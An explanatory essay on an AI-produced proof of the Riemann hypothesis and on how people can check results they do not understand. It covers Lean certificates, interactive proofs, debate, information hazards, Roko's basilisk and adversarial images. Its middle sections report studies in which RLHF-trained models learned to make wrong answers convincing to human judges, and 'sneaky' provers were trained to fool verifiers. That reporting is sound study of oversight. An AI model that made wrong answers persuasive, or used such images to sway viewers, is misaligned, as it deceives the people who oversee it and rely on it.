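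According to the same article, OpenAI published a 49-page proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, in October 2026. A few weeks later, Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said he had condensed the argument to half a page, which required him to decide which ideas the proof depended on. Sernau's team could use a checker to test whether a shorter version was still valid, so their success is weaker evidence that anyone understood the proof they shortened.

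*How Far Apart Are Two Proofs?* (2026) discusses when two proofs of a theorem count as the same proof, which a checker can't decide because it certifies only that each is correct. Since Sernau's team replaced some of the arguments when rewriting the proof, mathematicians may one day fully understand the short version without anybody having understood the long one. They would then know why the hypothesis is true, which is what they wanted. Whether they could have followed Claude's original proof would remain an open question, and probably few people would spend 16 years trying to answer it.

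### How far people have got

Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, started turning the code into ordinary mathematics almost immediately, with help from Claude and two other AI systems. The 22 November version of his guide is 265 pages long. Techno-Science described it as incomplete because several intermediate results still lacked proofs that researchers could easily follow.

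He has since explained the basic argument in 15 steps, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*. There are also two much longer accounts, one of 1,687 pages from the rh-lean-roadmap project and one of 1,155 pages by the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki. AI did much of the work on both, and nobody had yet reviewed either in full. On 2 December Olga Holtz of the University of California, Berkeley, published a six-page note, "The Riemann Hypothesis for humans", which drew on Rubinstein's guide and Sernau's shorter code. MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) describes the note as presenting the central mechanism without the computational detail.

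One of the main ideas in the proof is that divisibility limits how small a number can be. For example, a positive whole number divisible by 1,000 must be at least 1,000. The proof applies a similar rule to far more elaborate objects. If the primes strayed too far from the estimate, some of these objects would be too small for their divisibility, which is impossible.

The proof builds the objects through a chain of operations called theta lifts. Each extra lift strengthens the conclusion by the same amount, but the error grows with the square of the number of lifts, so the chain should be neither too short nor too long. Claude suggested the right length, which is about the square root of X for primes up to some number X. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by thezvi, quotes Alpöge's prediction that this would make mathematicians fall out of their chairs, to which he added,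 "And yet, what else could it be?"

People typically react that way to an idea they can understand but might not have found. Go professionals came to accept move 37 in much the same way. The argument also draws on familiar mathematics. Alpöge calls it a descendant of one that the Russian mathematician Sergei Stepanov used on a simpler relative of Riemann's problem. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio, reacting to an early analysis of the code, wrote that it contained basically all the number theory of the last 50 years.

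Few people know all of that number theory, so even a well-written proof may be too much for one reader. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported in early December that James Maynard, an Oxford number theorist, had said no human yet fully understood the proof. But mathematicians had had only two weeks to study it. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture, another famous problem, in 2002 and 2003, and other mathematicians took until about 2006 to publish complete accounts of it. In WIRED Japan's *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している*, Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London said that mathematicians working together could reduce the Riemann proof to fewer than 10,000 readable pages, and perhaps fewer than 1,000.

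### The human draft

Another mathematician may have been close to a proof without AI. Alessandro Masullo had worked on a different approach for almost 12 years. His 940-page draft appeared online a few hours after Alpöge's announcement, although he said himself that it was not ready. Brian Conrad of Stanford University, his former supervisor, called it credible and free of major gaps, according to a New York Times report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*

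About eight hours after the draft appeared, the colleague who had posted it added that several people had reported problems they found with the help of AI models. Rzeczpospolita's *Pracował nad dowodem niemal 12 lat i planował jeszcze rok* points out that on page 522 Masullo had left himself a note to state and prove the main theorems about the zeros. People checking the draft have since also found incorrect intermediate results. Conrad now says Masullo must make major revisions before anyone can judge whether the approach works.

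Masullo's draft is easier to read than Claude's code, but nobody can yet rely on its conclusion. It also doesn't settle whether people could have proved the hypothesis without AI. Repairing the argument would show that they could have, but even if Masullo can't repair it, somebody else might have found a proof given another century.

### Easier and harder cases

Some AI results have been much easier to understand. On 23 November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a new method for finding a minimum spanning tree, the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network. An engineer might use one to plan cable routes between towns. Their method uses no random choices, and its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network. Researchers had been looking for such a method for decades.

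In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) quotes three specialists who said the main ideas in their work were "entirely generated by AI", in this case OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The three verified, simplified and clarified those ideas. Although specialists had missed them for decades, these three could explain them to others soon after the model produced them.

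Geordie Williamson, a mathematician at the University of Sydney, has described doing similar work with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system. AlphaEvolve uses language models to propose changes to a computer program, scores each new version automatically and builds on the best ones. The resulting program can work for reasons nobody had in mind. Williamson has worked backwards from such a program to ideas that mathematicians can use. A program is a fairly good starting point for this because a person can run it on small examples, change a line and see what breaks.

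OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, released in September 2026, is a harder case. Engineers use these equations to model how liquids and gases flow. In *AI being great at math makes human mathematicians more valuable, not less*, the economist Campante cites Tao on how hard the proof is to understand, and asks whether a theorem has really been proved if no human can understand its proof. Campante expects this difficulty to make experts more valuable, since people need someone to work out what the AI has done before they can use it.

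On the day of the Riemann announcement, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University published a stronger Navier–Stokes result. They showed that, under the equations, a fluid that starts out calm can reach infinite speed with nothing pushing it. Their paper has 79 pages, and *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) puts its Lean code at about 600,000 lines, excluding a numerical part that the pair had not yet released. Mathematicians have had little time to study either proof, and nobody has reported seriously trying to explain one and failing.

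Finding time to study the proofs may be a bigger problem than their difficulty. In October OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results at once. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, says he downloaded all the Lean proofs and confirmed that they were internally consistent, "not that I understood any of them". If each result took a few experts a month to understand, experts would fall behind and some results could stay unexplained, even if every proof was well within their abilities.

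### What people want from a proof

In a summer 2026 lecture that McBurnett quotes, Tao said that mathematicians should care less about being first to prove something and more about "proof digestion". By this he meant explaining, reviewing and publishing a proof, and eventually finding the "right proof rather than its first proof". He said of the Riemann result, "We've learned almost nothing mathematically from what they did," according to The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*, and he compared it to strip-mining a landscape.

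In a March interview quoted by Understanding AI, Tao had said that mathematicians prize the problem because they are fairly sure a proof would need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Rubinstein's outline may already contain such a connection, since it links prime numbers, elliptic curves and theta functions in a way that Root.cz calls surprising. Tao's complaint was fair in November, but it could look dated within a year if people find other uses for that link.

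De Toffoli and Duede (2026) go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, arguing that a proof should be intelligible, so that mathematicians can grasp its ideas and share them. They say a proof matters because it lets people see for themselves that a claim is true, and in principle anyone can check it without trusting anybody. Someone who believes the Riemann hypothesis because a program accepted 17 million lines is relying on the word of others.

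De Toffoli and Duede are right that most people currently defer to a checker. But "empty" is too strong, because mathematicians now know that everything they had derived from the hypothesis is true. De Toffoli and Duede also accept that mathematicians routinely trust results from outside their own fields, so the difference is partly a matter of degree. And a theorem that fails their test in November may pass it later, once somebody finishes the explanation. The Hindustan Times reports that Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago took this view when he defended Alpöge. Calegari wrote, "Now the work on RH can begin," and agreed that a proof and an understanding of it are now "two quite different things".

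Other people expect proofs that humans will never understand, however hard they work at them. The New Indian Express calls the Riemann proof "beyond human comprehension, for now" and warns of a time when people no longer understand what machines are doing. A half-joking forecast from July 2026, quoted by thezvi, said the Riemann hypothesis would fall on 21 November, one day late. The next item in the forecast was an "utterly incomprehensible" proof about P and NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

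Logic supports this expectation better than the Riemann case does. Suppose a formula could take the length of any provable statement and give a maximum length for its shortest proof. A computer could then check whether any statement was provable by trying every possible proof up to that length. Turing showed in 1936 that no computer can do this for all statements, so no such formula exists. However high a limit anyone sets, some short statements can be proved only by proofs that exceed it.

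Some of these proofs would be too long for any machine, but others might be too long only for people. A long proof can still follow a simple plan, as the solution to the Tower of Hanoi does, so length alone wouldn't make it impossible to understand. Most of the known examples are also statements that logicians designed for the purpose. Mathematicians may rarely encounter others because they prefer problems that seem likely to have an explanation and give up on those that don't. An AI system that chose its own problems and only had to satisfy a proof checker would have less reason to avoid such problems.

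## Can people safely rely on results they do not understand?

A result that nobody understands can still be safe to use if people have a reliable way to check it, and checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Suppose you want two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,633. If you try dividing by each prime in turn, 23 primes will fail before you reach 89. But if somebody tells you the answer is 89 × 97, one multiplication confirms it, whether the answer came from a mathematician, a computer or a lucky guess. If the number had two more digits, finding the factors could take roughly ten times as many divisions, while checking them would take only a slightly longer multiplication.

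Lecture notes from MIT (2026) call an answer like this a certificate, meaning a short object that establishes a claim and is quick to check. A proof written in Lean is a certificate for a theorem. The proof is as trustworthy as the program that checks it, even if the AI system that produced it is unreliable.

### How Lean checks a proof

People and AI systems usually write Lean proofs using tactics, which are small programs that fill in the details. A separate program, the kernel, then checks the finished proof and accepts or rejects it, as the course text *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* explains.

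In Lean, a proof of "if A, then B" is a procedure that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. Suppose Lean's library contains a proof that every number divisible by 4 is even, and someone wants to prove that 12 is even. They apply the library theorem to 12 and supply a proof that 12 is divisible by 4, which consists of the number 3 and the calculation 4 × 3 = 12. The kernel works out what the theorem requires for 12 and what the supplied proof establishes. The two match, so it accepts that 12 is even. If the supplied proof had shown that 16 is divisible by 4 instead, the kernel would have rejected the step. It checks every step of a longer proof in the same way, and the check doesn't depend on why anyone took that step.

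The official kernel is only a couple of thousand lines of code, according to a discussion in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2024), so experts can read all of it, though they can still miss a mistake. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have therefore written kernels in several languages, since a bug in one is unlikely to be present in another. *Lean4Lean* (2024) describes one written in Lean itself, and notes that bugs that let false proofs through are rare and usually involve errors the developer never thought of and so never tested for. The Lean Kernel Arena tests the checkers on valid and invalid proofs, and ranks them first by how few invalid proofs they accept.

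An author can also mislead the user without breaking the kernel. Lean lets people write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, or add their own assumptions as axioms. Lean's reference manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as malicious code. For the strictest check, someone writes the theorem's statement in a file they trust. A tool called comparator then builds the submitted proof in isolation, runs it through the kernel and checks that it proves the trusted statement.

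Mathematicians have already relied on Lean to check a proof they couldn't fully follow. De Moura (2025), who created Lean, describes a team that finished checking a difficult theorem by Peter Scholze in July 2022. The team verified and simplified the proof without understanding all of it, and its leader said he could see only two steps ahead. Scholze had been "essentially unable to keep all the objects in my RAM" while looking for the proof.

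### Proving the wrong statement

A proof checker cannot verify that the statement it has checked is the one people meant. For example, Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose someone defines a prime as a number divisible by 1 and itself, and forgets to add that nothing else may divide it. Every positive whole number then counts as prime, so any even number is the sum of two "primes", 1 and the number just below it. The checker would accept this proof because it is correct, even though the statement it proves is useless.

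Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Solvers to Research*, distinguish the kernel's check of a proof from a review of what the statement means, which still needs expert judgement. OpenAI released more than 700 manuscripts, and according to Cosme Llópez (2026), in *A Software Infrastructure Proposal for Mathematical Research with AI Agents*, some of the Lean proofs among them appear to establish weaker results than the papers claim. He adds that AI is making formal proofs easier to produce much faster than it is making this kind of review easier.

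A theorem's statement usually takes far less work to read than its proof. To know what the Riemann proof establishes, someone needs to read a few lines and the definitions behind them rather than 17 million lines. But if a machine stated a theorem using concepts that no human could grasp, people could know it was true without knowing what it meant. They could use it only if it had consequences they could understand, such as a prediction about an experiment.

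### Questioning a prover you do not trust

For some claims, nobody knows a short certificate. For example, a proof that one player can force a win in a long game might have to cover every reply the opponent could make at every turn. An interactive proof can help with such claims. In this kind of proof, a questioner with limited computing power asks random questions of a prover who has unlimited computing power and may be lying.

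Suppose you want to convince a colour-blind friend that two balls, one red and one green, are different, though they look identical to him. He puts them behind his back, secretly tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them to you and asks whether he did. You will always be right if the balls differ, but if they are identical you can only guess, so your chance of being right k times in a row is (1/2)^k. That is 1 in 1,024 after 10 rounds and less than 1 in a million after 20.

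Your friend ends up almost certain that the balls differ, though he still can't see the difference and doesn't know which one is red. The test works only if he keeps the coin tosses secret. It shows only that you can tell the balls apart, which you could also do if they were the same color and one had a scratch. He still has to think about what the result means.

Mathematicians can use the same method for networks of points and links. A prover claims that two networks are different, meaning that no relabelling of the points would turn one into the other. The questioner secretly picks one, shuffles its labels, shows the prover the result and asks which network it came from. If the networks have the same structure, the shuffled copy could have come from either, so the prover has to guess.

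In 1990 the cryptographer Adi Shamir, building on work by others, proved that a fast questioner can use interactive proofs to test exactly those claims that a computer could settle with a moderate amount of memory, even if the computer needed an enormous amount of time. ("Fast" and "moderate" mean that the time or memory grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.) This result, written IP = PSPACE, covers, for example, the claim that the first player can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex, however large the board.

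The main technique turns a claim into a sum too long for the questioner to calculate. Suppose a formula has twenty variables, each either 0 or 1, and the prover claims to know the total of its values over all 1,048,576 combinations. The questioner asks the prover to add up the formula over all values of the last nineteen variables and send the result, a shorter formula containing only the first variable. The questioner then puts 0 and 1 into this shorter formula and checks that the two results add up to the claimed total. If that total is false, the prover can pass the check only by sending a false formula.

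The questioner then replaces the first variable with a random number from a large range, which leaves a claim about nineteen variables. Two different formulas of this kind agree for only a few inputs, so a false one will almost certainly give a false value at the random number. The prover must defend that value in the next round. After twenty rounds no variables are left, and the questioner puts the twenty random numbers into the original formula to check the prover's last value. If no variable is raised to a power above 3 and the range contains about a billion numbers, the probability that a false claim goes undetected is at most about 60 in a billion.

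People can therefore check some ideas that they cannot understand. However, the theorem assumes a prover with unlimited computing power, and a real AI system might be right about a claim but unable to answer the questions. The theorem also applies only to claims stated precisely enough to turn into a formula.

### Judging arguments instead

Many of the claims people most want to check aren't precise enough to prove. A government that asks an AI system whether to build a dam can check parts of the answer, such as how much water the reservoir would hold after a given amount of rain. But nobody can calculate whether the electricity is worth flooding a village without first deciding how much the village matters. A machine could prove that building the dam is the better choice under a particular weighting of the electricity against the village, but people would still disagree about the weighting.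 Strategic advice also depends on how other people will react, which nobody can check in advance.

For claims like these, people have to judge arguments, and a model can learn to make bad arguments convincing. Developers often train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the first model is trained to give answers with high predicted ratings. This rewards answers that people approve of, whether or not they are true.

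*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people could judge the output of two small models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In one task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge an answer about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens. In the other, 10 students had ten minutes to judge a computer program. On questions that a model got wrong both before and after training, the readers approved 41% of the answers before training and 65% afterwards. With a different reward system, their approval rate rose from 47% to 70%. By the same measure, the students' approval of wrong programs rose from 30% to 48%. The models barely improved at the tasks.

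After training, the question-answering model invented more believable evidence and contradicted itself less. The programming model wrote code that was hard to follow but passed the few tests the students ran. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the earlier ones, so they weren't being lazy.

Later work cast doubt on the cause. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts) that the training software had cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable. The model that gave the rewards never saw the passages. The question-answering model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly and could only learn to sound correct. When the three fixed these problems in one version of the experiment and switched to a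 newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, but they did not repeat the tests with people. The original team replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?* that many companies also cut long texts and that real reviewers often lack time to read the source.

The criticism seriously weakens the claim that ordinary training makes models misleading. It casts less doubt on the finding that people judged the answers poorly. The judges had the full passage and still approved about two-thirds of the wrong answers from a model that had learned to sound right, although they had only three minutes to find the evidence.

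### Making wrong answers easier to catch

Developers can also train models to write answers that are easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this with school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. A small model, the verifier, learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. A larger model, the prover, was randomly assigned a "helpful" or "sneaky" role. In the helpful role, it was rewarded for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in the sneaky role, for incorrect solutions that convinced it. The verifier then trained on the new solutions, and the cycle repeated.

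People working under a time limit became better at judging the helpful solutions as training went on, even though only the small verifier had guided the training. But they became worse at judging the sneaky ones, so the method also produced a model that was better at deceiving people. The helpful prover solved fewer problems than a model trained only to be correct, a loss of accuracy that the researchers call a "legibility tax". *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) avoids this loss by training one model to rewrite another's solutions so that they are easier to check. The rewriting did not reduce accuracy, but detailed tests with people are still to come.

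Another approach is to have two AI systems argue for opposite answers, in the hope that each will expose the other's mistakes. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested this on claims about COVID-19. Among people who started with mainstream views, accuracy rose from 64.2% to 71.1% after a debate. Accuracy fell from 63.4% to 55.9% after a conversation with a single AI adviser that argued for an assigned answer.

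In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) studied 507 people who judged claims about little-known science and technology. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated the claims in three short turns each. Individual accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, while a single adviser made no significant difference. When groups of judges combined their answers by weighted voting, accuracy reached 65.3%. Debate helped, but there were only two answers to choose from, so individual judges did only a little better than they would have by guessing at random.

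A more capable debater could be harder to judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites research by Engels and colleagues, who compared four ways for a weaker system to oversee a stronger one. Of the four, debate worked best for a given gap in ability, but every method succeeded less often as the stronger system improved.

### Explaining the paper on camera

Theoretical computer scientists now have to judge papers that their own authors may not understand. *Explaining the New Policies*, from STOC, one of the field's leading conferences, explains that AI tools let people make progress on important problems without understanding the problem or the field. In response, the committee for the 2027 conference limits each author to five papers and requires a video with every submission. STOC's public list has 1,665 papers, about twice as many as the conference received in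 2025 or 2026.

According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, a paper's video should last 20 to 30 minutes, and at least one author must appear in it and explain the main ideas and difficulties. Authors may use AI to prepare the talk but must give it themselves. STOC treats a paper without a video as withdrawn. Reviewers don't have to watch the videos, but they may reject a paper because the talk is poor, whatever the paper's technical merits.

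The rule makes human understanding matter for acceptance, but a recorded talk is a weak test of it. An author could rehearse a script written by AI, and nobody could interrupt with a question. Tao's standard, reported in The Stanford Daily's *'Like space aliens landing'*, is whether someone can give a talk about a proof "and take questions". Unexpected questions work like the colour-blind friend's secret coin tosses, because the author can't prepare every answer in advance. Authors of accepted papers may face such questions in Atlanta in June 2027, but only after STOC announces its decisions on 1 February. If a proof were beyond human understanding, no author could explain it honestly, and reviewers could reject it even if every Lean kernel had accepted it.

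## How could an idea harm someone who cannot understand it?

A harmful idea that nobody could understand would not persuade anyone by its reasoning, just as a proof that nobody can follow does not. If a machine wrote an argument for despair using concepts that no human could form, its readers would see only strange symbols. The ideas furthest beyond human understanding therefore seem to be the safest.

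An idea can harm people even if they can't fully understand it. They may act on a simplified version of it. They may follow a machine's advice because they trust the machine, although they can't judge its reasons. A signal such as a flashing light can also affect a person's brain before they have judged it.

### What survives simplification

Most people can't follow the physics of a nuclear bomb, but they understand that one bomb can destroy a city. Bostrom (2011) points out in *Information Hazards* that merely showing that such a weapon is possible helps anyone who wants to build another, because they then know the effort can succeed. He defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and could cause harm or help somebody cause it.

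Some of these hazards affect the person who receives the information. A mother on her deathbed will suffer if she learns from a letter that her son has died in a war, when she might have died in peace if it had come later. Someone who studies human biases may use the knowledge only to dismiss other people's objections. Blackmail works only if the victim knows about the threat. In all these cases, the information does harm because the person understands it. The exception is what Bostrom calls a neuropsychological hazard, where information does harm because of the particular way human brains work.

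Other hazards affect society, and their victims need not understand the idea involved. The blueprint for a weapon endangers people who will never read it. Drawing attention to a published but neglected idea can also be dangerous, because an attacker no longer has to search for it. Information can also weaken a useful norm. Honest people who learn that most of their neighbours cheat on their taxes may start cheating too.

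It is easier to imagine how an idea beyond human understanding could harm society than how it could harm a reader. A person with an AI system that could design and build a device based on the idea would need to know what the device did, but not why it worked.

Simplifying an idea can also make it false. Suppose a machine discovers that a drug helps patients with a certain combination of ten traits and harms everyone else. If people understand only that "the drug works", many without that combination will take it and be harmed. Bostrom's definition of an information hazard covers only true information, so the simplified claim does not strictly qualify, because it is false.

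### Roko's basilisk

The most famous idea said to endanger its readers is Roko's basilisk. A user called Roko posted it on LessWrong, a community blog, on 23 July 2010, according to Wikipedia's article *Roko's basilisk*. Roko imagined a future AI, otherwise benevolent, that commits itself to punishing everyone who had heard of it before it existed but failed to work tirelessly to create it. The threat could influence only people who knew about it, so reading the post would supposedly put the reader in danger. LessWrong's own article, also titled *Roko's basilisk*, traces the name to the legendary reptile that could kill with a glance.

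The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together* connects Roko's argument, in which a machine that doesn't exist yet could threaten people now, to a puzzle called Newcomb's paradox. In the usual version, a very reliable predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box if it expects you to take only that box, and nothing if it expects you to also take a second box containing a thousand dollars. Your choice can't change what is already in the closed box, yet people who take only that box usually end up richer. Roko's argument similarly requires the machine and the reader to predict each other well enough for a future punishment to influence a present choice.

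IFLScience's *Roko's Basilisk* quotes a report from the original exchange that the idea gave someone at an AI research institute terrible nightmares. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, replied furiously to Roko that a superintelligence would have a motive to carry out the blackmail only if people thought about it in sufficient detail. If he was right, anyone who couldn't follow the argument was safe from the blackmail.

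Yudkowsky banned discussion of Roko's basilisk from LessWrong for several years, which helped make it famous. Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, citing *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it. RationalWiki's article *Roko's basilisk* reports that Yudkowsky later called removing the post "a huge mistake".

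*A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* points out that most LessWrong users rejected the argument. The main objection is that the machine would have no reason to carry out its threat. Another page on the site, *Roko's Basilisk*, explains this with causal decision theory, the standard academic theory, under which an agent should choose the action with the best effects. Once the machine exists, punishing people uses up resources and can't change whether they helped to build it. Nobody seems to have surveyed decision theorists about the basilisk, but the argument fails under the theory that most of them learn first.

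Some other theories allow an agent to bind itself to a promise or threat in advance. According to the LessWrong account, though, agents who follow such theories need not give in to blackmail. If a person would ignore a threat whatever happened, the machine gains nothing by making it. The threat would also require a great deal of shared information and trust, and a reader in 2010 could not know what a hypothetical machine would do, since it might instead punish people who gave in to threats.

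One dissenting paper, *Roko's Basilisk may work on humans*, describes a version in which the machine tortures simulated copies of the people it wants to influence. But running the simulations would also use resources, so the machine would still need a reason to run them once it existed.

The basilisk's only reported harm is distress among people who had followed the argument. Many others lost interest once they thought about the machine's incentives. The case shows that a bad argument can frighten people who partly understand it, as many ordinary ideas can.

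### Following advice without the reasons

An idea that nobody understands can harm people more directly through deference. Bostrom imagines a man called Bob who believes that every sentence of a certain scripture is literally true and will do whatever it says. Bob doesn't know that one sentence tells him to drink sea water. If somebody tells him about that sentence, he will drink sea water and make himself ill. He needs to understand the instruction but not any reason for it, because he trusts the scripture.

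An AI system that had been right a thousand times could gain the same authority. If it recommended mixing two chemicals for reasons no chemist could follow, people might mix them anyway. They would have better grounds for trust than Bob had, because they would know the system's record. But that record would cover only the kinds of question the system had already faced. If the system had a new goal or met an unfamiliar problem, people who couldn't judge its reasons might not notice.

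Trust can also spread a mistake when everyone is honest and thinks clearly. Bostrom describes hundreds of drivers heading to the Glastonbury festival who reach a junction where vandals have damaged the signs. Each driver vaguely remembers the way, with a two-thirds chance of being correct. The first two misremember and turn right. The third remembers the festival being on the left, but he trusts their two memories over his own and turns right too, as does everyone behind him.

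There is a 1 in 9 chance (1/3 × 1/3) that the first two drivers are both wrong and the whole queue gets lost. In thick fog, drivers could not see the car in front to follow it, and about two-thirds of them would find the festival. Similarly, hospitals that adopted an AI system's treatment because other hospitals had could all make the same mistake.

People can partly protect themselves by judging an instruction when they can't judge the argument for it. Bob could have asked a doctor what sea water does to the body. The chemists could try a tiny amount of the mixture first. This works badly when the harm appears slowly or comes from many small actions that each look harmless.

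### Images that bypass judgement

The British science fiction writer David Langford did much to shape the popular picture of a deadly idea. In his story "BLIT" (1988), certain images kill anyone who looks at them because the brain can't process them safely, much as bad data can crash a computer program. A victim doesn't have to believe anything or even know what the image shows. Nobody has found an image like this, but some real images do make people ill.

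In December 1997, an episode of the cartoon *Pokémon* on Japanese television showed an explosion as flashing light. Bostrom reports that ambulances took 685 children to hospital and that 5–10% of viewers had mild symptoms, though mass hysteria may have caused some of these. He knew of no reports of lasting damage. *Electroclinical characteristics of photosensitive epilepsy* makes the stronger claim that all 685 children had seizures.

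People with photosensitive epilepsy can have a seizure when they see certain flashes or patterns. About 10–20% of children with epilepsy have this form. Many people who have it don't know they are at risk. *Case of convulsive seizure developing during electroretinographic recordings* notes that 76% of the people who went to hospital with seizures after the broadcast had never had one before.

The episode's story played no part in the seizures. *International Guidelines for Photosensitive Epilepsy* describes a later study of the televisions of 13 photosensitive children. The sets belonging to children who had seizures gave off a different mix of light from the other sets. The same scene could therefore be more dangerous on one screen than on another.

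Flashing light itself can trigger seizures, so broadcasters can guard against them without understanding exactly how they begin. Britain and Japan developed rules on flashing images, and those rules later spread around the world. Since adopting them, Japan has had fewer seizures that doctors attribute to television. But the rules don't cover everything that flashes. *Red-light flashing pens and seizures in children*, a case report from October 2025, describes seizures that toy pens triggered in two children.

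### Pictures that shift people's answers

Flashing light can cause a seizure, but it doesn't give the viewer any particular thought. Researchers have come closer to doing that with photographs altered to fool image-recognition programs. Slightly changing many of the pixels in a photograph can make a program label a bear as a truck, while a person still sees the bear, with a little visual noise. Until 2018, most researchers assumed such changes had no effect on people.

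In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested whether photographs altered to fool computer vision could also fool people. The 38 participants saw each photograph for 63 or 71 milliseconds and chose between two answers, such as cat and dog. The alterations changed each pixel's colour values, which range from 0 to 255, by at most 32. For comparison, the researchers also flipped the same alterations upside down and added them to upright photographs.

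People made more mistakes when the alteration was the right way up. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) appear to report the same experiment in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, and they estimate the increase at 4 to 9 percentage points. In another test, participants had to choose between two wrong answers, such as calling an aeroplane a cat or a dog. They picked the answer that the alteration favoured more often than chance would predict.

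When people could look for as long as they liked, the alterations generally didn't fool them. A small effect remained in a later test with cats and dogs, where the error rate was 13.5% with the alteration and 8.9% with the same alteration turned upside down. Veerabadran and colleagues acknowledge that the alteration may simply have covered up parts of the picture that people needed to see.

They therefore designed experiments with no time limit and much smaller changes, of 2 to 16 levels. In one experiment, 389 people saw two versions of the same photograph side by side. The photograph might show an omelette, with one version altered to push image programs towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". The participants had to say which version looked more like a cat or, in other rounds, more like a truck.

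With changes of only 2 levels, people gave the predicted answer 52% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. An image program that wasn't used to make the pictures gave the predicted answer 85.3% of the time. The effect on people grew with the size of the change, but even at 16 levels they made few mistakes when asked directly what a picture showed.

In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) questioned whether people and programs respond to the same thing in such images. They argued that earlier studies had found agreement partly because people made educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. When they controlled for this, agreement fell almost to chance. The later experiment with pairs of photographs is harder to explain this way, because people chose differently from the same pair depending on the question.

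### Stronger effects

Researchers produced much larger effects with programs trained to resist tampering. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) showed 119 people pictures for 200 milliseconds each and offered nine answers, such as dog, bird and crab. On their scale, two unrelated photographs typically differ by about 130, and the largest changes in the main tests measured 30. A change of 30 spread evenly over a picture would alter each number by about 20 levels out of 255, which is within the limit of 32 that Elsayed and colleagues used.

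About 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original subject. When the researchers aimed for a particular wrong answer, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference. Pictures based on ordinary image programs had almost no effect at the same size.

These people may not have been making a mistake, because if an alteration adds enough of a bird to a photograph of a dog, "bird" is a reasonable answer. The experiment does show how little a picture has to change, by this measure, before people see something else in it. But most of the results come from brief glimpses, and someone with a minute to look might notice the dog as well as the bird.

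Later researchers tried to tailor pictures to individuals. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied how 18 people read ambiguous handwritten digits, then made new ones meant to look different to different people, for example like a 3 to one person and a 5 to another. The share of digits for which a pair of people gave the two intended readings, in either order, rose by about 3 percentage points. Among those digits, the share for which each person gave the reading meant for them rose by about 12 points. The gains were modest, but the researchers had only a few hundred answers from each person.

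*Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect inside the brain. The researchers recorded from a region that helps recognise objects in three macaque monkeys, usually at about ten sites at a time. At one site, ordinary photographs produced between 54 and 294 electrical pulses a second. Versions with almost invisible changes produced an average of 514, while activity at nearby sites changed much less. The researchers didn't test whether the monkeys saw or did anything differently, and they call possible uses in people speculative.

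The programs are still poor guides to human vision in some respects. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) made 1,008 pictures, each of which led two tamper-resistant programs to confidently give different labels, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. The majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's answer about 86% of the time. Each of the four programs predicted it only 49–51% of the time on the pictures designed to set that program against another, which is no better than chance.

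These pictures were chosen to be hard for the programs, so the test exaggerates the usual gap between programs and people. But even 17 other programs, not used to make the pictures, agreed with people only 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Anyone who used such a program to plan an effect on human viewers would often get a different effect from the one they planned.

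### From a wrong label to a belief

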